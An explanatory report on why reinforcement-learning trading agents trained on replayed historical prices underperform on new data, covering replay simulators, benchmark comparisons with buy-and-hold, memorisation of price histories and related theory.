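# Why reinforcement-learning agents trained on historical data fail on new data, with trading agents as the main case

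## What does it mean to train a trading agent on historical data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards, without being told which decisions were right. After each action, the agent's surroundings, called the environment, respond with a new situation and a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total future reward. The best-known successes are in games such as chess and Go. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a survey, traces the use of reinforcement learning in trading back to a 2001 system by Moody and Saffell, which directly optimised a measure of trading performance adjusted for risk.

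Most trading agents learn from a price record, a fixed historical series of prices and other market data. Many earn good profits on that record but do worse on later prices. To see why, it helps to know what an agent does during training and what its score measures.

### One stock, one decision a day

For example, a trading agent might manage $10,000. At each day's close, it chooses whether to hold none, half or all of the money in one particular stock.

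The state is the information the agent has when it decides, which here means recent prices and the share of its money already in the stock. The action is the choice it makes. The reward is the number it receives after acting. In trading, this is usually the change in the portfolio's value from one step to the next, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026). The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training means changing the network's weights.

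Working systems have the same parts in larger numbers. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition task with the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index. The state has 181 numbers: the cash balance, 30 prices, 30 holdings and four technical indicators per stock. The action is a list of 30 quantities to buy or sell.

Buying costs a fee now and may pay off later, so the agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time rather than today's reward alone. Reinforcement learning calls this sum the return, but "cumulative reward" avoids confusion with the financial term for the percentage gain on an investment. The sum is usually discounted, meaning that a reward *k* days ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a dollar earned 100 days from now counts for about 37 cents. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an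 agent with this γ as planning as if each step had a 1% chance of being the last. The value function gives the expected cumulative reward from a given state onwards if the agent follows a given policy.

Two algorithms are common in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and keeps each adjustment small.

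### Inside a replay simulator

An agent learning by trial and error needs many trials, and real trades cost money. Developers therefore build a replay simulator, a program that plays back historical prices and keeps track of the agent's simulated trades and account balance.

Suppose the stock closes at $100 on Monday and at $102 on Tuesday, and trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded. One step of the simulation then goes like this:

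1. The simulator reads Monday's row of the record and adds the agent's current position, which is all cash. Together these form the state.
2. The policy returns an action, say "half".
3. The simulator charges the fee. Buying $5,000 of stock costs $5, which leaves $9,995, half of it in the stock.
4. The simulator moves to Tuesday's row and reads the price, which has risen 2%.
5. It works out the new portfolio value, $10,094.95, and reports the difference, $94.95, as the reward.

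Tuesday's state now contains Tuesday's price and a position slightly above one half, since the stock part has grown. The loop continues to the end of the record, which completes one episode, and then starts again. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) trained each agent for 1,200 episodes on a training record of 1,468 trading days, so the agents saw the same days repeatedly and could have memorised them.

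The order of events within each step matters because misaligning actions and prices by one row of data gives the agent a profit that no trader could have made. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) includes a minimal simulator in which the agent observes a day's closing price, trades at that price, and earns the next day's price change. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) makes the more cautious assumption that each order is filled at the following day's close.

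The agent's purchase did not change Tuesday's price. The state therefore has two parts, the context, which includes prices and which the agent's actions cannot change, and the agent's own position, which they do change. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments, builds this division into its currency-trading environment. Its "market state" holds the last 60 price changes and the time of day, and its "agent state" holds only the current position. The reward is the position times the price change, minus a fee whenever the position changes.

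Go, Deb and Banerjee (2026), in *Plan Before You Trade*, write the assumption down formally. The probability of tomorrow's market state, given today's, is the same whatever the agent does:

P(next market state | market state, action) = P(next market state | market state)

Economists call a trader whose orders don't affect the price a price taker. Treating a trading agent as a price taker is reasonable for small orders in a busy market, but not for orders large enough to move the price, an effect called market impact.

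If that assumption holds, a price record is enough to calculate what any trade would have earned, including trades nobody made. On that Monday, "nothing" would have earned $0 and "everything" $189.80, which anyone can work out from two prices and a fee. The same is true of whole sequences of trades. Today's action changes tomorrow's position, and so tomorrow's fees (going from half to everything costs about $5, going from nothing to everything $10), but these effects can be calculated too. Three choices a day over 250 days make more than 10^119 possible sequences, and one year of prices determines the profit of every one of them.

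Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, worked out the general theory, mostly for problems such as placing jobs on cloud servers. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment, and "exogenous inputs" are what this report calls context. In their model, the agent's own part of the state and the reward follow known rules, and only the process that produces the context is unknown. One complete sequence of contexts is a trace. They show that, given a trace, one can calculate any policy's score. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, conclude that such an agent need not explore, that is, try apparently inferior actions to learn what they yield. They also prove that if either the reward or the effect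 of an action on the agent's own state is unknown, a learner that never explores can keep making the same mistakes indefinitely.

Standard algorithms leave much of this information unused. PPO, run in a replay simulator, learns only from the rewards of the actions it took. Sinclair and colleagues point out that such a learner has to discover by trial and error that its actions never affect the context. Using the whole trace is also risky, because the best sequence of trades computed from it depends on future prices, which an agent won't know when it trades.

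### Two other ways to learn

Replaying a recorded context differs from offline reinforcement learning, though the two are easily confused because both use old data. An offline learner has a log of states, actions and rewards that somebody else's decisions produced, and it cannot calculate what another action would have brought. Medical records, for example, show how patients fared on the treatment their doctors chose, but not how they would have fared on a treatment the doctors rejected. The log therefore provides no evidence that a policy favouring actions missing from it would work. Sinclair and colleagues stress that replay avoids this problem, since the context would have been the same under any policy.

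Other environments can generate new situations. Salaorni and colleagues include an elevator problem in which a formula generates random passenger arrivals on each floor, so developers can produce as many new episodes as they need. Many video games used in research also build a new level each time. An agent in such an environment can still overfit if its developers train it on only a few levels, but they can always make more. Developers of a trading agent can't generate more real stock market data for 2016 to 2021.

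Replay is also used outside finance. The same collection has a dam-control environment built on daily records of Lake Como from 1946 to 2010, with 52 years for training and 13 for testing. The context in this environment is the inflow of water and the demand for it.

### Splitting the record and keeping score

Developers divide a price record into three consecutive periods. The earliest is the training set, on which the algorithm adjusts the policy. Developers use the next, the validation set, to choose between versions of the agent, such as versions trained with different learning rates. They should use the latest, the test set, only once, at the end. Lin and colleagues trained on 2016 to 2021, validated on 2022 to 2024 and tested on January 2025 to July 2026. Go and colleagues used a moving window with eight years for training, one for validation and one for testing. They repeated the process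 after shifting the window forward a year at a time, which gave them three test years instead of one.

The data has to be split by date, with the test period after the training period. Shuffling the price record and setting aside a random fifth, as one can in many other fields, would put test days between training days. Since the state usually includes several weeks of past prices, the training set would then contain much of the test set. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) trains on two years of minute-by-minute prices and tests on the following quarter to avoid such "temporal leakage".

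A test score means little until one subtracts trading costs and compares the result with a baseline. Costs depend on turnover, the share of the portfolio that the agent trades. In the study by Lin and colleagues, each sale and each purchase costs 0.15% of the amount traded. Their median agent paid 0.0281% of its portfolio per day in trading costs, or about 7% over a year of 252 trading days.

An agent's return is usually compared with that of a strategy that requires no skill. In buy-and-hold, the investor buys on the first day, putting the same amount into each stock if there are several, and never trades again, so the proportions drift as prices move. An equal-weight portfolio, also called 1/N, is returned to equal proportions at regular intervals by selling some of what has risen and buying more of what has lagged. The two strategies' returns can differ a good deal. Over the test period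 of Lin and colleagues, buy-and-hold in 103 Taiwanese stocks gained 240.1% and a daily rebalanced equal-weight portfolio 218.1% after costs, so an agent that gained 230% would have beaten only the equal-weight portfolio. Both figures are inflated because the list contains only companies that survived.

Profit alone also ignores risk. The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate, roughly what a safe government bill pays, by the standard deviation of returns. If a strategy earns 0.05% a day above that rate and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, its daily Sharpe ratio is 0.05. Gundersen (2022) explains in *The Sharpe Ratio* that multiplying by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, √252, converts this to an annual ratio, here about 0.8. The choice of measure can change how an agent compares with buy-and-hold. An agent that always keeps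 half its money in the stock and half in safe bills earns about half the extra return of buy-and-hold at half the risk, so in a rising market it makes clearly less profit but has about the same Sharpe ratio.

### The gap and the shortfall

The generalisation gap is a policy's score on its training data minus its score on data it was not trained on. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two of its causes. "Intrinsic" error arises even when the test environment follows the same probabilities as the training environment, and "external" error arises when those probabilities change. Trading adds a further source of error, because the agent trains in a simulator but trades in a real market.

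Write *A* for the policy's score on the training record. Let *B* be its expected score, still in the simulator, on fresh traces from the process that produced that record. *C* is its expected score in the simulator once the process has changed to whatever it is later, and *D* is its expected score in the real market at that later time. Then

gap = *A* − *D* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*) + (*C* − *D*)

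The difference *A* − *B* measures overfitting. It tends to be positive because training selects a policy that did well on this particular record, including its accidental patterns. *B* − *C* measures the effect of distribution shift, a change in the process that produces the data. *C* − *D* measures simulator error, which arises when the simulator ignores how the agent's orders move prices or fills trades at prices nobody could have obtained. If an agent made 60% a year on its training record, would have made 30% on fresh traces of the same kind and 20% after the market changed, and actually makes 15%, its gap of 45 points consists of 30 points of overfitting, 10 of distribution shift and 5 of simulator error.

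Only *A* is directly observable. *B* can't be measured because history contains only one run of the old process, and a single test year gives an estimate of *C* that depends heavily on luck. A backtest, a test of the strategy on past data, also can't reveal the last term, even when the test years are carefully held out, because the same simulator produces both scores. Many published agents have been tested only with backtests. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) notes that many earlier studies used environments in which the agent's trades had no effect on prices.

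An investor cares most about the shortfall, which is how far the policy's score on new data falls below that of a simple benchmark. The invented annual returns below show how much the shortfall can differ from the gap. Agent 1 is the one just described.

| | Training years | New data | Gap | Shortfall against buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0 |
| Agent 1 | 60% | 15% | 45 points | none: ahead by 5 points |
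| Agent 2 | 6% | 6% | 0 | 4 points |

Agent 1 lost three quarters of its apparent skill on new data but was still worth using. Agent 2 did exactly as well on new data as in training, but its owner would have done better to buy and hold the stock. Buy-and-hold learns nothing, so it cannot overfit, but it still did 10 points worse on new data because the stock did better in the training years.

For that reason, researchers often score agents by how much their return exceeds the benchmark's. On this measure, Agent 1 falls from 40 points ahead to 5 ahead, while Agent 2 improves from 14 points behind to 4 behind but still loses to the benchmark. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study of agents that learn from images, similarly says of its own bounds that a small generalization gap helps only if the agent performed well in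 training.

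## How badly do these agents do on unseen data?

In one of the broadest tests of reinforcement-learning traders, the agents mostly did worse than buy-and-hold, often by a wide margin. The test is part of *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2026), a study of whether large language models can decide when to buy and sell stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues built a backtesting framework called FINSABER for the study and ran older methods through it for comparison, including four reinforcement-learning algorithms.

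### Twenty years of S&P 500 stocks

The tests run from 2004 to 2024 in one-year windows. At the start of each window, a selection rule picks stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500. The candidates include companies that later failed or left the stock exchange, so the test does not favour firms that survived. An agent trains on up to two years of earlier prices, then trades a single stock for a year. It can hold the stock or cash but cannot bet on its price falling. Li and colleagues average the results over all stocks and windows.

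The four algorithms are PPO, A2C (advantage actor-critic), SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Each trains one network to choose actions and at least one more to estimate future reward.

Li and colleagues used four rules to select stocks. One draws five stocks at random. Another takes the stocks that have risen most over roughly the past 100 trading days, excluding the latest 21. A third takes the stocks whose prices have recently moved least. The last comes from FinCon, a language-model trading system, and favours stocks with a high past Sharpe ratio and a low correlation with other stocks. The table gives the average Sharpe ratios.

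| Selection rule | Stocks tested | Buy-and-hold | A2C | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Largest recent gains | 84 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Lowest volatility | 63 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| FinCon | 80 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

TD3 scored 0.17 on the random stocks and 0.19 on those with the largest recent gains. The language-model agents did no better on the random stocks, scoring −0.25 and 0.09, although their models' training data may have included information about the test years. ARIMA, a classical forecasting method, here predicts the next price change from the last five. It beat buy-and-hold on some lists, scoring 0.54 on the stocks with the largest recent gains and 0.53 on FinCon's choices.

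Part of the agents' deficit may come from holding cash. On the random stocks, PPO earned 3.3% a year, 49% of buy-and-hold's 6.7%. Its volatility, the standard deviation of its returns over a year, was 50% of buy-and-hold's. An investor who always kept half the money in the stock would have had about the same return and volatility as PPO. With the other half in safe bills, the Sharpe ratio would also match buy-and-hold's. But the formula Li and colleagues give for returns includes no interest on days out of the market, while their Sharpe ratio subtracts a risk-free rate of 3%, so holding cash lowers the ratio.

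Holding cash that earns nothing can lower the Sharpe ratio substantially. If a stock returns 11% a year with a volatility of 27%, and the risk-free rate is 3%, its Sharpe ratio is (11 − 3)/27, or 0.30. With half the money in cash, the ratio drops to (5.5 − 3)/13.5, or 0.19, which is close to PPO's score. PPO's timing may therefore have been no better or worse than chance. SAC did worse than that, earning 21% of buy-and-hold's return with 45% of its volatility.

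The agents also had little training data, because two years of one stock is only about 500 trading days. Li and colleagues used public defaults for most settings and did not tune them, because their study was mainly about the language models. They tested the language-model agents' deficits for statistical significance, but not those of the reinforcement-learning agents. Their results are good evidence about off-the-shelf agents, but weaker evidence about the best agent a specialist could build.

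### Agents that turned into buy-and-hold

Li and colleagues also reran a much shorter test from earlier work on language models. It covers four well-known stocks from October 2022 to April 2023. These are the results for two of them:

| | Netflix: return | Netflix: Sharpe ratio | Amazon: return | Amazon: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 43.08% | 1.326 | −13.25% | −0.460 |
| SAC | 42.87% | 1.325 | −13.22% | −0.440 |
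| TD3 | 42.87% | 1.325 | −13.22% | −0.440 |
| PPO | 40.18% | 1.420 | −9.49% | −0.576 |

SAC and TD3 are different algorithms, yet their results on both stocks match to the last digit, including volatility and the largest loss from a peak. Both agents almost certainly bought as much as they could at the start and never sold. One possible cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. It was 0.02 for SAC and 0.03 for TD3, roughly a hundred times PPO's, and steps that large can push a policy to an extreme action and leave it there.

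SAC gained 43% on Netflix in six months without learning anything about when to trade. A common trading rule based on moving averages lost 8% on the stock over the same months, so a researcher who compared SAC only with that rule could have reported a win of 51 percentage points. On Amazon, the same behaviour lost 13%. Published wins from rising markets therefore mean little unless researchers compare the agent with buy-and-hold in the same stocks.

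Even a comparison with buy-and-hold can mislead over a short period. On Netflix, PPO made less money than buy-and-hold but had a higher Sharpe ratio because its returns varied less. On Amazon, it lost less money but had a worse Sharpe ratio, because dividing a loss by a smaller volatility gives a more negative number. A researcher could therefore use either measure to report that PPO beat buy-and-hold on one of the two stocks.

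Over the full two decades, PPO no longer beat buy-and-hold on Netflix, with an average Sharpe ratio of 0.54 against 0.62. It also trailed on Tesla (0.47 against 0.63), Amazon (0.51 against 0.55) and Microsoft (0.34 against 0.46).

### Against the equal-weight portfolio

An agent that trades one stock can only choose when to own it, while a portfolio agent also chooses among stocks, which gives it more ways to do well. The natural benchmark for a portfolio agent is the equal-weight portfolio, which uses no forecasts and so has no forecast errors.

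In *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Aarnio (2025) trained three agents on ten large US stocks, using data from 2010 to 2019. The test data ran from 2020 to 2024, which includes the Covid crash. Each trade cost 0.1% of the amount traded. Aarnio tuned each algorithm's settings and repeated the training with several random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and its random choices.

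In the thesis, the equal-weight portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08. DDPG, an older relative of TD3, reached 0.92, A2C 0.84 and PPO 0.81. None of the three differed significantly from equal weighting. The p-values lay between 0.46 and 0.51, so if the agents were as good as equal weighting, gaps at least this large would appear about half the time. Five years of data are therefore not enough to show that the agents were worse.

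The Taiwanese study by Lin and colleagues supports the same conclusion with many more agents. Of its 100 agents, 36 beat a daily rebalanced equal-weight portfolio and 29 beat buy-and-hold. Some agents in any large group will win by luck, so a paper that presented only one of the 36 would misrepresent the method.

### Why the published record looks better

Many papers report that their agents do well on unseen data. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management* (2018) is an early example, in which the agent beat a rebalanced equal-weight portfolio in average daily return (p = 0.039) and Sharpe ratio (p = 0.013).

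In *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025) reviewed 167 studies and concluded that reinforcement learning generally outperforms traditional methods. The gains were modest in the 45 studies on portfolio management, while most of the 62 on algorithmic trading reported substantial gains. The largest gains were in market making, which means continuously offering to both buy and sell a security and earning the difference between the two prices.

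This is a fair summary of what researchers have published, but it is weak evidence about how well the agents work. Hoque and colleagues graded performance with labels such as "moderate" and "high", based on each study's own results. For their statistical checks, they generated an artificial dataset of 167 studies designed to reproduce the patterns they had seen in the literature, so the data would agree with the literature even if the literature were wrong.

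Published results are biased in the agents' favor, because the researchers chose the stocks, the test years and the rival strategies, and an agent that loses money is harder to publish. FINSABER has the opposite bias, because nobody tuned its reinforcement-learning agents. A carefully built agent probably does better than those in FINSABER and worse than the typical published result.

A more sceptical review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, covers public research up to August 2026 and sorts results by the kind of test behind them. A simulation that includes costs can show what a strategy would have earned under those cost assumptions, but not how it would do on later data. The review found strong historical results, but no general AI method that made a lasting profit after costs and adjusting for risk. It adds that this does not mean private systems cannot work.

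### Two careful positive results

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful tests with favourable results. The researchers, most of whom work at the bank J.P. Morgan, first presented it at a workshop in 2023. Their PPO agent divides its money between cash and the sector indices of the S&P 500, such as energy or health care. Using whole sectors reduces the risk of picking companies already known to have done well.

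Sood and colleagues ran ten one-year tests, covering 2012 to 2021. For each test, they trained five agents with different random seeds on five years of data, used the sixth year for validation, and tested on the seventh. They report the average of all five agents rather than the best one, which removes one common source of luck.

The agent was compared with mean-variance optimisation, a standard method that estimates each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then calculates the portfolio with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. The agent had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.17 and an annual return of 12.1%, compared with 0.68 and 6.5% for mean-variance optimisation. The agent also changed its holdings less.

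However, the optimiser used for comparison was weak because it estimated average returns from only the past 60 days. If a sector's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the standard error of a 60-day average is about 0.13 percentage points a day, or more than 30 points a year. With errors this large, an optimiser will often put money in the wrong sectors.

Sood and colleagues did not compare their agent with buy-and-hold or with equal weights. The S&P 500 rose from 1,258 at the end of 2011 to 4,766 at the end of 2021, about 14% a year before dividends. The agent earned less than that, but its volatility was only 12.5%, so it may have done better for the risk it took. The simulation also left out trading costs, which would reduce the returns of an agent that trades daily far more than those of a passive investor.

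The ten test years include the sharp fall of March 2020 but no long decline like that of 2008. The test data may also have slightly influenced the training settings. Sood and colleagues used the same settings throughout and chose them partly through a search on validation data. Each test year except the last is also the validation year of the next window, so if the search covered all the validation years, it used nine of the ten test years. The study is good evidence that an agent can beat a common textbook method in a rising market, but it cannot show that the agent would have beaten an index fund.

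*AlphaZeroBeta* addresses several of these objections. It reports 22 consecutive half-year tests from 2014 to 2024 on each of seven stock indices in the United States, Europe and Asia, with a new agent trained from scratch for each test. The simulated costs range from 0.05% to 0.30% of each trade, plus fees for borrowing shares. Each agent buys some stocks and sells an equal value of borrowed ones, so a general rise in the market adds little to its profit. The agents had higher Sharpe ratios than buy-and-hold and two optimisation methods.

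This test is harder to pass by luck or by simply holding stocks, and it includes the falling market of 2022. The candidates are the companies that belonged to each index at the time, except for one of the seven indices, Shanghai, where the study uses a February 2025 list that omits companies that had dropped out by then. The results are still simulated, with trading costs that do not rise with order size.

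Other favourable results depend on an unusual benchmark. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, report a Sharpe ratio of 0.94 and a compound return of 24.6% for their agent in a test from 2000 to 2020. The "equal-weight" portfolio in the same test lost 42.6%, which seems impossible for an ordinary basket of the largest US stocks over those years. Their version buys some stocks and sells others short, unlike a standard equal-weight portfolio. By their formula, the agent's 24.6% is its total return above the risk-free rate over all 21 years, or about 1% a year.

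### Trading on live prices

Live trading avoids many of the weaknesses of a backtest because a developer cannot tune an agent on prices that do not exist yet. Paper trading, in which a program places simulated orders at current market prices, has the same advantage.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) tested trading methods in a backtest on 2025 data, then in paper trading, then with real money. The ranking changed considerably after the backtest, as several weak methods became competitive and many of the strong machine-learning methods lost their lead. With real money, none of the methods beat the market, and all had negative alpha, meaning they earned less than their exposure to the market would explain. Paper trading predicted the real-money results better than the backtest did, especially for alpha and the Sharpe ratio.

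These results cover AI trading methods in general, so they do not show how reinforcement learning compares with the alternatives. They also come from a single market. *FinRL-X* (2026), which describes software for building trading systems, reports paper trading in US stocks from October 2025 to March 2026. The trial was meant to check that a strategy would run correctly through a real broker's system, and the paper says the period was too short to establish any alpha.

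Longer records are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* found few audited accounts of AI systems trading real money. It also cites evidence that hedge funds marketed as using AI did well at first but lost some of their advantage as the technology spread. An audited record applies only to the amount of money and the period it covers.

### The missing training scores

Agents often do worse than simple benchmarks, but this does not show how large the generalisation gap is. Measuring the gap requires both training and test scores, and most studies publish only the test score. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sood and colleagues give training scores.

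Without training scores, a poor result on unseen data could mean either that the agent memorised its training data or that it never learned much. PPO, for example, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 on random stocks. If it scored 2 in training, it had probably memorised its two years of prices, and more data could help. If it scored only 0.2, it had hardly learned anything, and more data might not help. The collapse of SAC and TD3 into buy-and-hold looks more like a failure to learn than like memorisation, but only their training scores could confirm that.

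Lin and colleagues go further than most by reporting both validation and test results for the same 100 agents. Of these, 67 beat the equal-weight portfolio on the validation years, but only 36 did on the test years. Some of that drop is expected, because they used the validation scores to choose which version of each agent to keep.

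## How does an agent memorise a price history?

A simulator that replays historical prices can run indefinitely, but the agent sees the same prices on every pass. In *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025), a study that adds language models' stock recommendations to PPO, agents trained for 400,000 steps on prices from 2013 to 2018. At one step per trading day, they went through the same 1,500 or so days about 265 times. A longer run lasted 2 million steps. Repetition lets an agent practise managing its cash and holdings, which differ from one pass to the next, but it adds no information about prices.

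An agent can memorise a price history by learning to recognise particular moments in it and to act on what happened next. Training scores are the clearest evidence of this. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports them alongside scores on new data. Trade execution is the task of selling (or buying) a given number of shares within a set time at the best possible price.

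### Why repetition looks like evidence

Suppose a stock rises or falls by 1% each day with equal probability, whatever happened before. Nobody can profit from such a stock except by luck. A record of 500 days contains about 250 rises, and an agent that held the stock for exactly those rises, and cash the rest of the time, would multiply its money by 12 before costs (1.01^250). Ordinary training pushes an agent towards this policy:

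1. On the first pass, the agent happens to hold the stock on day 212. The price rises the next day, and the agent receives a reward.
2. The algorithm adjusts the network so that holding becomes slightly more likely in that state.
3. On the next pass, day 212 comes round again, with the same recent prices before it and the same rise after it. Holding earns the same reward, and the algorithm adjusts the network in the same direction.
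4. After a few hundred passes, the agent holds the stock on day 212 almost every time. In the same way, it learns to be in cash before each fall.

Step 3 would go differently in a live market, where the next day that looked like day 212 would be as likely to precede a fall as a rise. Over many such days, the adjustments would roughly cancel out. They add up in replay because the agent receives the same reward 265 times, once per pass, for a single price change.

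The agent must also tell day 212 from other days, which is usually easy. Lin and colleagues give their network 70 features for each of 103 stocks over the past 20 days. That makes 144,200 numbers, and no two days have the same set. A large enough network can use the differences to treat two similar days in opposite ways, even if the state contains no date.

On new data, no state matches one from the old data. The network's output depends on which old days the new day resembles, and in this imaginary market that resemblance doesn't help predict the next price change. The agent would switch between stock and cash about every other day. At 0.1% per switch, 250 switches over 500 new days would cost it about 22% of its money, with no expected gain to offset the loss.

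Memorisation affects value estimates too. The value of a state is an average over everything that could happen next. Developers could calculate that average if they could rerun the market many times from one moment, but a price record contains only one continuation. An agent that treats the moment as unique must therefore use that continuation as the average. Zhang and colleagues explain that this estimate can be far off, and that averaging over what followed similar moments would improve it.

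In many other applications, the agent's own behaviour supplies variety, as when a robot sees something new by turning left instead of right. But an agent in a replay simulator meets nearly identical episodes again and again, as Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues point out in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025). Hudson River Trading, a quantitative trading firm, describes on its technical blog an agent that learned a policy with unexplained spikes, which the firm put down mainly to overfitting. The firm tried to add variety by starting each training episode from a random state. This made the agent's trades more varied but did not solve the problem. That would be expected if the random starts changed only the agent's position, because the agent could still memorise the same price changes.

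### An artificial market

With real prices, a gap between training and test scores may also reflect a change in the market. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty with an artificial market whose rules never change. Prices follow Brownian motion with drift, in discrete steps:

p(t+1) = p(t) + α + σξ(t)

Here p(t) is the price at step t, and the drift α is the average change per step. The volatility σ sets the size of the random part, and ξ(t) is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody can predict ξ(t), so an agent can usefully learn only α and σ from past prices.

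The agent observes the last 30 price changes and then commits to a schedule for the next 30 steps. The schedule is a list of fractions a(31), …, a(60), which add up to 1 and give the share of the stock to sell at each step. Its reward is

Σ γ^(t−31) a(t) p(t) − (1/30) Σ γ^(t−31) p(t)

where both sums run from t = 31 to t = 60. An agent that sells evenly scores exactly 0. The discount factor γ is about 0.977, which means that money received 30 steps later counts half, so waiting pays only if the price is rising fast enough.

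Zhang and colleagues trained a standard DDPG agent on datasets of three sizes and tested it on new price sequences. They averaged the scores over five random seeds.

| Training samples | Training score | Score on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.03 | 1.41 | 2.63 |
| 10,000 | 2.54 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Training on more samples lowered the agent's training score but improved its results on new prices. An agent that has memorised a sample can schedule the whole sale for the step at which the discounted price peaked, so its training score includes profit from the random draws as well as the drift. With 1,000 samples, the network can do this often. With 100,000, it cannot store every peak, and a schedule that fits the peak in one sample does badly on other samples with similar recent prices. The algorithm then gets better scores from a single rule that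 works across all of them. Gains and losses from the random draws average out under that rule, which is why the training score falls.

With the largest dataset, the training and new-data scores are nearly equal at about 1.84, which is roughly what this agent can earn without knowing future prices. The agent with 1,000 samples scored 2.2 above that level in training but only 0.4 below it on new data, so most of its gap of 2.63 came from an inflated training score rather than worse performance on new data. It still earned about three quarters of the attainable score on new data, so it must have learned something about the drift as well as memorising noise.

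Plots of the schedules show the agent trained on 1,000 samples selling nearly everything at a few sharp peaks, while an improved agent sells smoothly. Zhang and colleagues treat the peaks as a sign of overfitting. Sales do not move the price in this market, so even an agent that knew the drift exactly would sell everything at one step, the one with the highest expected discounted price. The memorising agent therefore errs not by concentrating its sales but by choosing when to sell based on accidents in the training data.

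Karzanov and colleagues found a similar reversal with real prices. Their PPO agent divides money between shares, government bonds and a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. In results averaged over 20 runs, a version rewarded only for returns overfitted the training data and did not learn a strategy that was profitable on new data. Another version, which had a different reward and was trained partly on reshuffled prices, did worse in training but better in both later periods.

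### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues call their general model offline reinforcement learning with dynamic context, or ORDC. "Offline" refers only to the contexts, which come from a fixed dataset, so the model describes replay rather than ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

The agent observes a context *c* and a state *s*. In this model, the state covers only the agent's own situation, such as the time left and the shares still to sell. Most of the detail in *c* is irrelevant. The part that matters for rewards and for the market's next move is the latent context *x* = φ(*c*), where φ is an unknown function. In the artificial market, *c* is the list of 30 price changes and *x* is the pair (α, σ). The model assumes that *c* determines *x* exactly, which is not quite true even in the artificial market, because 30 noisy changes give only an estimate of the drift.

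Theorem 1 concerns a learner that does not know φ. It assumes that contexts, states and actions come from discrete sets and that each reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner already knows the simulator's rules for the agent's own state. For some markets that satisfy these conditions, any algorithm needs at least

T = Ω( |C| log(|C|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) )

context samples to estimate values accurately. The symbols have these meanings:

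- T is the number of context samples, and Ω means "at least some constant times".
- |C| is the number of different contexts that can occur.
- ε is the largest error allowed. Write Q*(c, s, a) for the expected cumulative reward from taking action *a* in context *c* and state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The learner's estimate must be within ε of Q* for every combination of *c*, *s* and *a*.
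- δ is the permitted probability of missing that target.
- γ is the discount factor.

The required number of samples grows slightly faster than the number of contexts. Ten market indicators with ten possible levels each make 10 billion contexts. Halving the permitted error quadruples the required number of samples. That number does not depend on how many states and actions there are, because a learner that knows the rules for its own state can work out the effects of its states and actions without more market data.

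The theorem is weaker than it first appears, because of the markets Zhang and colleagues use to prove it. They divide the contexts into three equal groups. Each context in group 0 leads to its own context in group 1, which gives a reward of 1 at each step. A group 1 context repeats with probability *p* and otherwise leads to its own context in group 2, which gives no reward and repeats forever. The value of starting in group 0 is γ/(1 − γ*p*). With γ = 0.99, that is about 9.1 if *p* is 0.90 and 16.6 if *p* is 0.95. Each context in group 1 has one of two possible values of *p*, and the learner is not told which contexts share the same one, so it has to gather evidence on each context separately, which takes many samples.

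But the agent's actions make no difference in these markets, since the reward depends only on the context, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy is therefore optimal, so a learner could get every value badly wrong and still lose nothing by its decisions. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the data needed to estimate values accurately, but it does not show that trading well needs as much. An algorithm such as DQN makes worse trades only when errors change how it ranks the actions, so an error that raises all the estimates equally does no harm. Choosing among a few simple policies may also take far fewer traces than Theorem 1 suggests, since each trace can be used to score all of them, as Liang and colleagues note.

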